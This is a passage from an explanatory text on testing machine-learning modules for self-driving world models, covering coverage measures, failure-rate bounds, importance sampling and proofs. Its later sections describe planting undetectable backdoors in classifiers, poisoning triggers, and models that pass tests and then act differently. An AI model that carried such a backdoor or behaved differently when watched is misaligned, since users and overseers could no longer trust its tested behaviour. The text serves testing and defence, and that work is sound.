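
Testers call such a list a covering array. Shorter ones may exist, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes that the smallest possible size is generally unknown.

| Stated set | Size | Largest share that 45 tests can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of values | 1,125 | 100% |
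| Triples of values | 15,000 | 36% |
| Groups of four values | 131,250 | 7.2% |
| Complete combinations | 9,765,625 | 0.0005% |

Pairwise testing can miss any failure that requires three or more conditions at once. Suppose the driving model stops detecting a pedestrian only at dusk, on a wet road, with a van beside her. The tests must include each pair of these conditions, but the pairs may occur in three different tests, all of which the model passes.

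How much this matters depends on how many conditions a typical failure involves. Research at NIST between 1999 and 2004 found that one or two conditions caused most software failures, and that progressively fewer required three or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends testing all combinations of four to six values, though it acknowledges that this does not guarantee finding every defect. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) found that for train control software, even testing all combinations of four values might not give reasonable assurance. The software's behaviour also depended on timing and on exact numerical values, which a short list of options leaves out.

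NIST's evidence comes from conventional programs, in which each decision usually depends on a few variables. A perception module combines thousands of pixels, so developers cannot assume that its failures follow the same pattern. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) used covering arrays for conditions with discrete options and searched continuous quantities for failures. The search helps test values between the listed ones, but not conditions that nobody thought to list.

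### Activity inside the network

Another approach is to measure which parts of the network the tests have activated, so that nobody has to list conditions in advance. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one test input. If $N$ is the set of neurons and $o_n(x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$, then

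$$\text{neuron coverage}=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ o_n(x)>t\ \text{for some test input}\ x\}|}{|N|}.$$

The idea of measuring how much has been tested comes from code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. It is of little use for neural networks because nearly every input runs the same code. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, one random input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10 percent of the neurons.

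DeepXplore altered images both to activate new neurons and to make several networks trained for the same job disagree. It used disagreement as the test oracle. The method found thousands of errors. In one, a driving network steered correctly on an image but steered into a guardrail on a slightly darker version. Because the search optimized for disagreement as well as neuron coverage, its success did not establish that coverage helps find errors.

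Later studies mostly found that coverage helps little. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion in its title. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. On one elaborate coverage measure, higher-scoring sets tended to contain fewer adversarial images (rank correlation −0.54). *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) also concluded that coverage is a poor indicator of fault detection.

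*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed an earlier finding that coverage-guided searches are less effective than gradient-based ones. However, retraining a network on gradient attacks did not repair the defects found by coverage-guided searches. The two methods may therefore find different defects, which is a reason to use both.

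Researchers have continued to propose new measures. The rationale, according to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), is that internal states that familiar inputs rarely produce are more likely to accompany errors on unfamiliar ones. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether coverage responds to errors or just to new inputs. They made small changes to the spelling or wording of 5,000 texts that a language model had classified correctly. The changes altered the model's answer for one set of texts but not for a comparison set.

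Texts that caused errors and texts with harmless changes both raised coverage, but the ones that caused errors raised it by only 0.32 percent more on average. In models of the type that includes Llama-2, for example, a measure that counts unusually high or low outputs rose by 0.221 with the errors and by 0.216 with the harmless changes. Simple neuron coverage at a high threshold separated the two sets better in these models, rising by 0.041 with the errors and 0.019 with the harmless changes. Coverage was more useful as a measure of variety. In 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, it correctly ranked a varied test set above two sets made up mostly of near-copies, and the larger of those two above the smaller.

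Measured coverage depended heavily on the threshold. The same kind of test set covered 97 percent of Llama-2's neurons at a threshold of 0.25, 60 percent at 0.50 and 37 percent at 0.75. A developer can therefore report nearly complete or rather low coverage from the same tests by changing the threshold.

NeuraL Coverage (NLC), a leading measure from 2023, avoids thresholds by measuring how widely the neurons' outputs vary. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower this score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In this example, the final score is 62.5 if +5 and −5 come first, and 100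 if +10 and −10 do. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42 percent below the highest.

They argue that a coverage measure should never fall when testers add a test, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum so that testers can tell how much remains. They also stress that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults, since a few tests of extreme cases may find many faults while leaving ordinary cases untested.

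Low neuron coverage could suggest that the driving company's test scenes are too alike, but high coverage would be weak evidence that the perception module works. The evidence for world models is even weaker because these studies tested image classifiers and language models.

### Requested, realized and valid tests

Simulation adds a further difficulty, because a simulator may not produce the situation that a tester requests. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose a method of counting test evidence when a world model serves as the test environment and a driving system is under test. They distinguish the situations that testers requested, those that actually occurred (realized coverage), and those for which at least one run provides valid evidence (valid realized coverage). If $\Omega_{\text{req}}$ is the set of requested situations and $\Omega_{\text{valid}}$ is the set with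 valid evidence, the last of these is

$$C_{\text{valid}}=\frac{|\Omega_{\text{valid}}\cap\Omega_{\text{req}}|}{|\Omega_{\text{req}}|}.$$

Suppose a team requests 20 situations and the simulator produces 15, but for three of them every run contains a serious simulation error. Realized coverage is then 75 percent, and valid realized coverage is 60 percent.

Cui and colleagues sort the runs before counting them. The right-hand column below extends their categories to tests of the world model itself.

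| Result of a run | Example | When the driving system is under test | When the world model is under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid failure | The car hits a vehicle that plausibly fails to give way | Counts as a failure | No fault, if a real car would also have crashed |
| Duplicate failure | The same pattern of collision occurs again | Counts once towards the variety of failures | Repeated errors with one cause should also count once |
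| Conditioning failure | A request for a pedestrian on a rainy night produces a daytime scene with only vehicles | Does not count | A failure, if the model should have followed the request |
| Artifact | The car makes an emergency stop because of a break in the simulated map | Does not count | A failure, if the world model caused it |

A lorry that passes through a crash barrier is therefore an artifact to discard in one kind of test and an error to look for in the other. Both kinds need a test oracle outside the world model to recognise it.

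WM-Cov also gives a rule for when to stop testing. Testers may stop when recent runs have added almost no coverage and almost no new kinds of valid failure, the uncertainty about the failure rate is small, the share of artifacts is low, and no required situation is missing. Because testers choose the thresholds and the list of required situations, they can make the rule too easy to satisfy. Runs can also stop finding new failures simply because the test program keeps producing similar scenes.

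In one experiment, Cui and colleagues sorted 1,219 events from a traffic simulator into 230 valid failures, 299 other valid safety-critical events and 690 artifacts. Most of the events that looked dangerous were therefore not evidence about the driving system. They then compared methods of selecting 100 events.

| Selection method | Coverage score | Valid failures | Artifacts or invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|
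| Random | 0.236 | 15 | 55 |
| Highest risk | 0.092 | 100 | 0 |
| Widest coverage | 0.243 | 17 | 58 |
| WM-Cov | 0.229 | 99 | 0 |

WM-Cov combines risk, realism and new coverage, and subtracts penalties for repetition and artifacts. It found nearly as many failures as selection by risk, across a much wider range of situations. (The formula for this coverage score does not exclude artifacts, which may be why random selection scored slightly higher.)

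The method heavily penalises events labelled as artifacts, so the absence of artifacts is less impressive than it looks. The method's success also depends on correct labels. In an audit of 141 events, the labels agreed in 41 percent of cases, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.281. None of the disagreements involved artifacts, and most were about which failures were duplicates, so counts of distinct failures are less reliable than counts of artifacts.

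Cui and colleagues tried the stopping rule on a collection of runs assembled to resemble a world model's output. WM-Cov stopped after 66 runs with no artifacts, while selection by coverage alone needed 109 and admitted some artifacts or invalid runs. Selection by risk stopped early but covered only a narrow range of situations.

Another experiment used WorldDreamer, a neural world model that generates sensor data, inside the DriveArena simulator. The researchers requested 360 runs, covering two driving systems, six scene descriptions and two durations. Of these, 304 produced a complete record and 56 a partial one. In the 5-second runs, the driving system VAD completed all 90 and UniAD completed 84. In the 7.5-second runs, VAD completed 72 and UniAD completed 58. A further 80 runs used different routes, and 74 of them were complete.

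These figures show that counting requests can overstate the amount of testing, and that coverage with one driving system may not carry over to another, even when the requests are identical. They do not measure the safety of either driving system or the realism of the images. The choice of driving system also matters when the world model is under test, because it determines which actions the model has to predict.

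### Actions missing from the recordings

Tests can cover every listed road and weather condition and still include few of the actions that a new planner would choose. Oefinger and colleagues call this the *action-coverage gap*. A driving world model learns $p(o'\mid o,a)$, the probability of the next observation $o'$ given the current observation $o$ and the action $a$, but its training data include only the combinations of $o$ and $a$ that human drivers produced. Statisticians use the term off-policy evaluation for the general task of judging one way of acting with data from another.

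Suppose the company has 10,000 recordings of cars approaching a stopped lorry. The driver brakes in 9,990 of them and swerves in ten. A world model that is always wrong about swerving can still make correct predictions for 99.9 percent of the recordings. If a new planner swerves in half of these scenes, half of its decisions depend on predictions that the company can check against only ten recordings. If the planner accelerates into the next lane instead, the company has no recordings to check the prediction against.

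The gap in the recordings affects both training and testing. Hansen and Wang found that world models tend to hallucinate where training data are sparse, and testers would need the same missing recordings to detect the errors. Collecting more ordinary driving would fill the gap slowly, since another 10,000 recordings might add ten swerves. Staging manoeuvres on a test track would be faster, but only for scenes that a track can safely reproduce.

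A test report should state coverage of combinations of scenes and actions separately for each workload, because the planner's queries include many actions that never occur in the labelling team's recordings.

### A proposed standard for simulators

Oefinger and colleagues propose a five-level standard for the evidence a world model needs before developers can rely on it to evaluate a driving policy. A world model must satisfy each level before it can qualify for the next. The standard adapts two principles from the assessment of conventional simulators. A simulator must be accurate enough for a declared purpose, and its developers must state the limits within which their claims hold.

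| Level | What developers may claim | Required evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks plausible | Scores for visual quality and smoothness over time |
| L1 | The simulated world responds to actions | Different commands produce correspondingly different results |
| L2 | Verdicts are valid within declared limits | Agreement with real behaviour inside the limits, a maximum length of prediction, and a detector that refuses inputs outside the limits |
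| L3 | Developers can tell whether the simulator or the policy caused a failure | Known signs of simulator failure and a procedure for separating the two causes |
| L4 | Good results in simulation predict good results in reality | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

The evidence so far covers only the lower part of the standard. Oefinger and colleagues tested Vista and Epona on 400 clips, and both satisfied L0 and L1. L1 requires only that a model follow commands significantly more often than chance. Vista met L1 even though only 8 percent of its simulated paths ended within 3 metres of the commanded endpoint, compared with 28 percent for Epona. Both models did badly when commanded to start from rest or to stop.

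For L2, the researchers measured only how long each model stayed close to the commanded path. Vista did so for 1.6 seconds and Epona for 3.2, or about 22 and 44 metres of road at 50 kilometres an hour. They compared the predictions with the command, not with the motion of a real car, so the results do not establish that the predictions were physically correct during those times.

The network that estimated each path from the video had an average error of 0.77 metres on real clips. This is too small to explain the gap between Vista's average error of 4.56 metres and Epona's 2.35. But the researchers generated Epona's videos themselves and used existing ones for Vista, so differences in preparation may account for part of the gap.

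Nobody tested the rest of L2's requirements, or any of those in L3 and L4. There is not yet a general method for detecting inputs outside the limits. L3 requires records of real failures, which are scarce. Oefinger and colleagues also leave open whether the levels are in the right order and whether they are sufficient together.

Even L4 may not close the action-coverage gap, because developers can measure the correlation between simulation and reality only for policies they have already run on a road or test track. A simulator that evaluates ten cautious policies accurately may still be wrong about an eleventh that swerves where the others brake.

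## What a clean test record can support

What developers can conclude from test results depends on coverage, how they chose the inputs, and whether the module failed on any of them. A single failure disproves some claims about a module but not others. If a module passes every random trial, developers can put an upper limit on its failure rate. An adversarial search that finds no failures supports a conclusion only if developers know how good the search is at finding them.

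### What one failure proves

A vision system that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle makes an error that no person would make. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against the common criticism that such errors prove AI systems have no real intelligence. They think these critics wrongly assume that intelligence lies on a single scale, on which any system that fails an easy task must rank below everyone who can do it. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments, and there are too many goals and environments to combine into one number without making arbitrary choices.

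A network that works differently from a brain should also fail in different places, so an odd error reveals a blind spot but little about the system's other abilities. Optical illusions fool people, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. Success on one task is equally limited evidence about other abilities, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against inferring broad ability from a high IQ test score. For the same reason, good labels from the driving model are weak evidence that it can evaluate an emergency manoeuvre.

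Soundness allows no exceptions, so a single odd error still disproves it, however capable the module is otherwise. Testers only have to confirm that the input was valid and the output was not. A narrow fault can also be serious. A failure to detect pedestrians beside red vans can kill someone, even though it implies little about the module's general ability.

### Random trials without a failure

If a module fails on a share $p$ of a workload's inputs, the probability that it passes $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To find an upper limit $u$ for the failure rate, we ask which rate would produce a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

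$$(1-u)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad u\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-u)$ is close to $-u$ when $u$ is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. After 300,000 trials without a failure, developers can say with 95 percent confidence that the module fails on fewer than one input in 100,000. If the true rate were higher, they would see a clean record less than 5 percent of the time.

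One failure in the same 300,000 trials would disprove soundness, but it would raise the limit on the failure rate only modestly, to about $4.7/n$, or one in 63,000.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without any intervention by its test driver. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. "Probably" here means about 63 percent confidence, because a car with exactly that rate would have a 37 percent chance of a clean record. At 95 percent confidence, the limit is three failures per million miles. They add that their conclusion might stop holding if human drivers became more aggressive around such cars.

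Testers can easily overstate $n$. A camera that takes ten frames a second records 300,000 frames in just over eight hours, but neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. If each scene lasts a minute and the model either handles all of it or fails throughout, the recording contains only 500 independent trials, and the limit is 0.6 percent of scenes. An unreliable test oracle also raises the limit, which doubles if the oracle detects only half of all failures.

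Choosing among several versions also weakens the result. If a company tests 20 versions that each fail on one input in 100,000, any given version has a 5 percent chance of getting through its 300,000 trials without a failure. The chance that at least one does so is 64 percent, and the company might then release that version as the safe one.

A low failure rate may still mean many failures if people use the module often. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay on research at OpenAI, considers this with a simple model that treats every failure rate as equally likely before testing. After $n$ clean trials, the chance of at least one failure in the next $m$ uses is

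$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

After 300,000 clean trials, the chance of at least one failure is about 1 percent over the next 3,000 uses, 50 percent over the next 300,000 and 99 percent over the next 30 million. The starting assumption is pessimistic for a module that engineers already have good reason to trust, but a test series is still weak evidence about a much longer period of use.

### Carrying the limit to another workload

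The rule of three applies to the workload from which the testers drew their inputs. To extend it, let $q_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $q_{\text{new}}(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in the tested workload and in the new one, and let $r(x)$ be the probability that the module fails on $x$. Suppose no input is more than $c$ times as frequent in the new workload. Then

$$\sum_x q_{\text{new}}(x)\,r(x)\ \le\ c\sum_x q_{\text{old}}(x)\,r(x).$$

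The new failure rate is at most $c$ times the old one. With 300,000 clean trials and $c=100$, the limit rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, since the limit covers the case where all the failures lie among the inputs that have become more frequent.

The table shows what 300,000 clean trials on ordinary labelling work would establish about the driving company's other workloads. The ratios are invented.

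| New workload | Largest increase in any input's frequency | Limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| More labelling of the same kind | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Alarms in a city with five times as much rain | 5 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Simulation that concentrates on near-collisions | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Planning that picks the best of 1,000 random manoeuvres | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Planning with manoeuvres that never occur in the recordings | No finite ratio | None |

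The fourth row assumes that each candidate manoeuvre is as likely to cause a failure as a labelling input. The planner can choose a badly predicted manoeuvre only if at least one candidate is badly predicted, and the chance of that is at most 1,000 times the rate for a single candidate. A planner that uses the cross-entropy method can do worse, because its search may move towards the model's errors, as happened with DINO-WM on the Wall task.

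In the last row, the tests could never have included some of the new inputs, and the module might fail on all of those. If the company knows that such inputs make up 2 percent of the new workload, it can still calculate a limit for the rest and add 2 percentage points. Without knowing their share, it can't calculate a limit for the whole workload.

Developers can rarely calculate the ratio exactly, since a camera almost never records the same image twice. They have to group inputs into kinds, such as wet junctions at night, and compare how often each kind occurs in the two workloads. This assumes that the module fails equally often on a given kind of input in both. A coverage report can show which kinds the tests never reached.

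### The price of very low failure rates

Aircraft controls must meet much stricter standards than one failure in 100,000. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli from NASA's Langley Research Center, considers a system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10 billion hours of operation. At that rate, testers would wait an expected 1,141,550 years to see a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Establishing the limit with 95 percent confidence from a clean record would take three times as long.

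The problem is milder for road vehicles. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical company that believes one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. By the rule of three, the company would need 300 million clean miles to show that its cars are worth deploying. Waymo has reported more than 200 million autonomous miles, but it changed its software many times along the way. Strictly, each change restarts the count, because the earlier miles tested a different system.

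Engineers have tried to avoid starting again by extrapolating from past repairs. Butler and Finelli applied this idea to a program whose failure rate fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent per input over six versions. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft standard. The last fault would take about 340,000 years of running, on average, to appear.

Redundancy could reduce the testing needed to support a low miss rate if the systems' misses were known to be independent. Two systems that each miss one pedestrian in 100,000 would then both miss the same pedestrian only once in 10 billion. But Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it. The assumption is even harder to defend for trained modules, because shared encoders and similar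 training data produce correlated misses.

These limits are well known in software engineering. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but warns that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

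### When an adversarial search finds nothing

The rule of three does not apply to an adversarial search, even though such a search may seem to provide stronger evidence than random trials because it targets failures. The program chooses its inputs instead of drawing them from a workload, and each choice may depend on earlier results.

The conclusion depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that the module has a serious fault, and let $d$ be the probability that the search would find such a fault if it existed. After an unsuccessful search, the probability of a fault is

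$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{1-\pi d}.$$

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a fault before testing. If the search would find 90 percent of such faults, finding nothing lowers the probability to 9 percent. If it would find 10 percent, the probability falls only to 47 percent, however many hours the search took.

BASINLENS found no severe failure in 45 percent of its 64-query searches of PushT, although such failures existed. Repeating a search helps if the repeats can fail for different reasons, but a search that cannot reach a region of the input space will miss any failures there every time.

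Developers can estimate $d$ by running the search on modules with known faults, such as older versions or copies in which engineers have planted faults. This assumes that the search is about as good at finding unknown faults, which may not be true. For example, one search that Uesato and colleagues tested reran every starting condition that had caused a failure during training. It found no failures for one simulated robot, although the robot still failed from other starting conditions. Training had taught the robot to handle the rerun conditions without removing its weakness.

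Spending half the budget on random trials keeps the result from depending entirely on the searcher. If all $n$ trials pass, the random half alone supports a limit of $6/n$, even if the adversarial half was useless.

### Estimating a failure rate from a biased search

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind developed a way to use a search both to find failures and to estimate how often they occur. They tested agents that drove a simulated racing car, where failure meant hitting a wall, and agents that kept a simulated humanoid standing, where failure meant falling over. Their main example, a humanoid agent, failed about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, which is more episodes than the agent's entire training took.

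These failures are too few to train a network to predict failure, so Uesato and colleagues used records from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often. They trained a network on these records to output $f(x)$, the estimated probability of failure from starting condition $x$. The test program then drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest $f(x)$, and repeated this until the agent failed. It needed a median of 5 episodes to find a failure for the driving agent, compared with about 1,000 for random testing, and 33 for the humanoid, compared with about 110,000.

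The share of failures in such a search is far higher than in ordinary use. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each trial a weight. If testers draw inputs with probability $q(x)$ and the workload has probability $p(x)$, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,C_t,$$

where $C_t$ is 1 if trial $t$ ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose a type of junction makes up one in 10,000 scenes in use, and testers raise its share to one in 100. Each failure there counts as a hundredth of a failure. If the model fails 20 times in 10,000 trials, all at such junctions, the estimated rate in use is one in 50,000.

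According to a theorem in the paper, the most efficient $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)$ times the square root of the true failure probability. An inaccurate $f$ makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still correct on average if every input that can cause a failure has some chance of being selected. Developers can use the same weights to reuse old test results for a new workload if the same condition holds.

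Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needed for its estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95 percent of the time.

| Task | Random testing | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

They also tried to find the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents. Under random testing, 36 of the agents never failed, so their clean records gave no basis for choosing among them. Importance sampling exposed the weaker ones, and the agent selected using it was more than three times as reliable as the one selected using random testing.

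The method assumes that older versions of an agent fail in ways related to the final version. If the final agent has a new weakness, $f$ may be close to zero in the situations that expose it, so testers will rarely try them. With a limited number of trials, the estimate will then usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the search, which at most doubles the amount of testing. If no weighted trial fails, the estimate is zero, and developers have to use the rule-of-three bound multiplied by the largest weight.

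### Forecasting failures from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use information that a pass-or-fail record discards. A language model may refuse a dangerous request every time testers try it and still have a small probability of complying. They call this the request's *elicitation probability* and use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest values in a much larger one:

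1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each request, either from the probabilities the model assigns to its words or by drawing many answers.
2. Convert each value to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of requests that score above $\psi$.
4. Extend the line. The score that one request in $n$ exceeds is $-(\log n+b)/a$.

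The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. In an invented example, one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1.1 percent, and one in 1,000 has at least 6.6 percent. These probabilities have scores of −1.5 and −1, so each tenfold increase in scale adds 0.5 to the score. The method predicts that one request in 10,000 will reach 19 percent and one in 100,000 will reach 37 percent, although no request in the test came close to either figure.

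Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across all settings, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts were far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of about a factor of 250. It underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

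The forecasts assume that requests in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, so they do not cover attackers who adapt or new uses of the system. They also depend on only ten scores. But they avoid a weakness that Jones and colleagues point out in adversarial search, which can find failures too rare to matter and miss others by searching the wrong inputs.

This method would suit a world model that samples random futures. Developers could sample 1,000 futures for each scene, count the impossible ones, and use the counts to forecast how many would occur in the worst scene a larger fleet would encounter. They would need a test oracle fast enough to check every future. The forecast would still miss some failures, because they show no warning signs in ordinary scenes.

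### Failures that no tester can trigger

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* discusses an extreme example proposed by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number with exactly two prime factors, and nobody has published them. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those two factors. The model can easily recognise them by multiplying them, but a tester would have to find them to trigger the failure, and no known method can do that with existing computers.

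Random trials would not help, because they have practically no chance of drawing the factors. A forecast from near misses would also fail, because no other input has any effect. A limit on the failure rate could be correct for years and become useless once somebody published the factors. The essay generalises the example to any condition that is easier to recognise than to produce. For instance, a model that learned from web text might behave differently after a certain date.

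A developer might put such a trigger in a model, or training might produce a system that aims to pass its tests and then act differently. As Drexler argued, the second possibility is less plausible for a component that only predicts than for an agent with its own goals. Some language models can distinguish tests from real use, so a clean record may show only how they behave during tests.

Cryptographers have proved that the first route is possible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company adds a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that only someone with a secret key can use. That person can change a few digits of any application to make the classifier approve it.

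Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which let a program check that a message came from the holder of a key. The altered classifier behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. Without the key, no efficient test can find any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures and that testers can only run the classifier, since its code might reveal the added check.

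The second construction stays hidden even from testers who have the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The dishonest company follows the agreed training method but replaces its random starting numbers with numbers that only look random. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this stays hidden for two simple kinds of network that rely on random features. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems, such as finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions).

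The theorem is compatible with the rule of three. Inputs with the secret pattern are extremely rare in ordinary use, so the rule's limit on the failure rate still holds for honest customers. It does not hold for an attacker, who deliberately uses inputs that the testers had no practical chance of drawing. The proofs do not extend to every large network, and accidental faults are unlikely to be so well hidden. The proofs matter most to a company that builds on an encoder from a supplier it does not trust.

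Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that do not require finding the backdoor. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company followed the agreed method, but this is harder if the bank also relies on the company to design the training. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the bank knows how large the attacker's changes to the input are. Further training is less promising, because they showed that signature-based backdoors can survive it.

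Attackers who can only add falsely labelled examples to the training data cannot give a trigger this kind of cryptographic protection, as Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. The attack works only if the model can learn the trigger from labelled examples, and a defender with as many examples can then learn it by repeating the training. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theorem. However, the defender must first obtain examples of the trigger, and the theorem covers reconstructing a trigger, not detecting that one exists.

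### Searching over descriptions

To address his own example, Christiano proposed *relaxed adversarial training*, which makes the adversary's task easier by letting it submit a description of an input, called a pseudo-input, instead of an actual input. The adversary can submit "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", although nobody can yet write such an input. An overseer judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on an input that fits the description. If so, training penalises the model.

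Christiano required that it be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and that the adversary be able to easily find one on which the model fails, if any exists. The first condition excludes descriptions such as "any input that would make the model cause harm", because no model could behave acceptably on them.

The essay replaces this strict exclusion with a weighting by likelihood. For a description $\alpha$, the penalty depends on

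$$P(\alpha)\times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour}\mid\alpha),$$

where $P(\alpha)$ is the probability that an input in use fits the description. If a pedestrian stands beside a red van in one scene in 10,000, and the driving model would miss her half the time, the product is one in 20,000.

Testers can estimate both numbers for the red van by collecting or staging such scenes. For RSA-2048, they cannot run the model on even one example, so the overseer has to infer the model's behaviour from its internal workings. This requires far better tools for reading networks than the probes Balogh and Jelasity tested on chess models, since the probes' readings often had little to do with the models' moves. The essay also proposes using an enhanced version of the model as its own overseer, but the two could then have the same fault. It presents the scheme as a research agenda and lists these difficulties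 as open problems.

### Proofs in place of tests

Dalrymple and colleagues go further and argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They propose *guaranteed safe AI*, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

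A proof can cover inputs that no tester could produce. If a verifier proves that a car keeps a safe distance for every possible input, the proof covers even inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048. But the proof is about the car in the mathematical world model, and the real world may behave differently. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on six levels, and a trained simulator that nobody can interpret is on the second lowest, just above having no world model at all. The driving company's model also belongs on the second-lowest level.

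They also show how errors in the world model weaken a proof. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

Suppose the driving company uses its 300,000 clean trials to justify an $\epsilon$ of one in 100,000. At ten steps a second, an hour of driving has 36,000 steps, so the proof guarantees safety for that hour with a probability of only about 70 percent. Reaching 99.9 percent would require an $\epsilon$ of about one in 36 million, which takes 108 million clean trials by the rule of three.

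Experts can avoid some of this testing by building the world model from physical laws and checking it themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this will not work for human behaviour, which is too complex to predict with a model that people can also understand. They suggest listing everything a person might do and proving the system safe in each case. A pedestrian on the kerb might step into the road at any moment, so a car that had to be safe in every case would slow down for everyone on the pavement. The company could let the car drive faster by removing some possibilities from the list, but would then need evidence that pedestrians rarely do those things.
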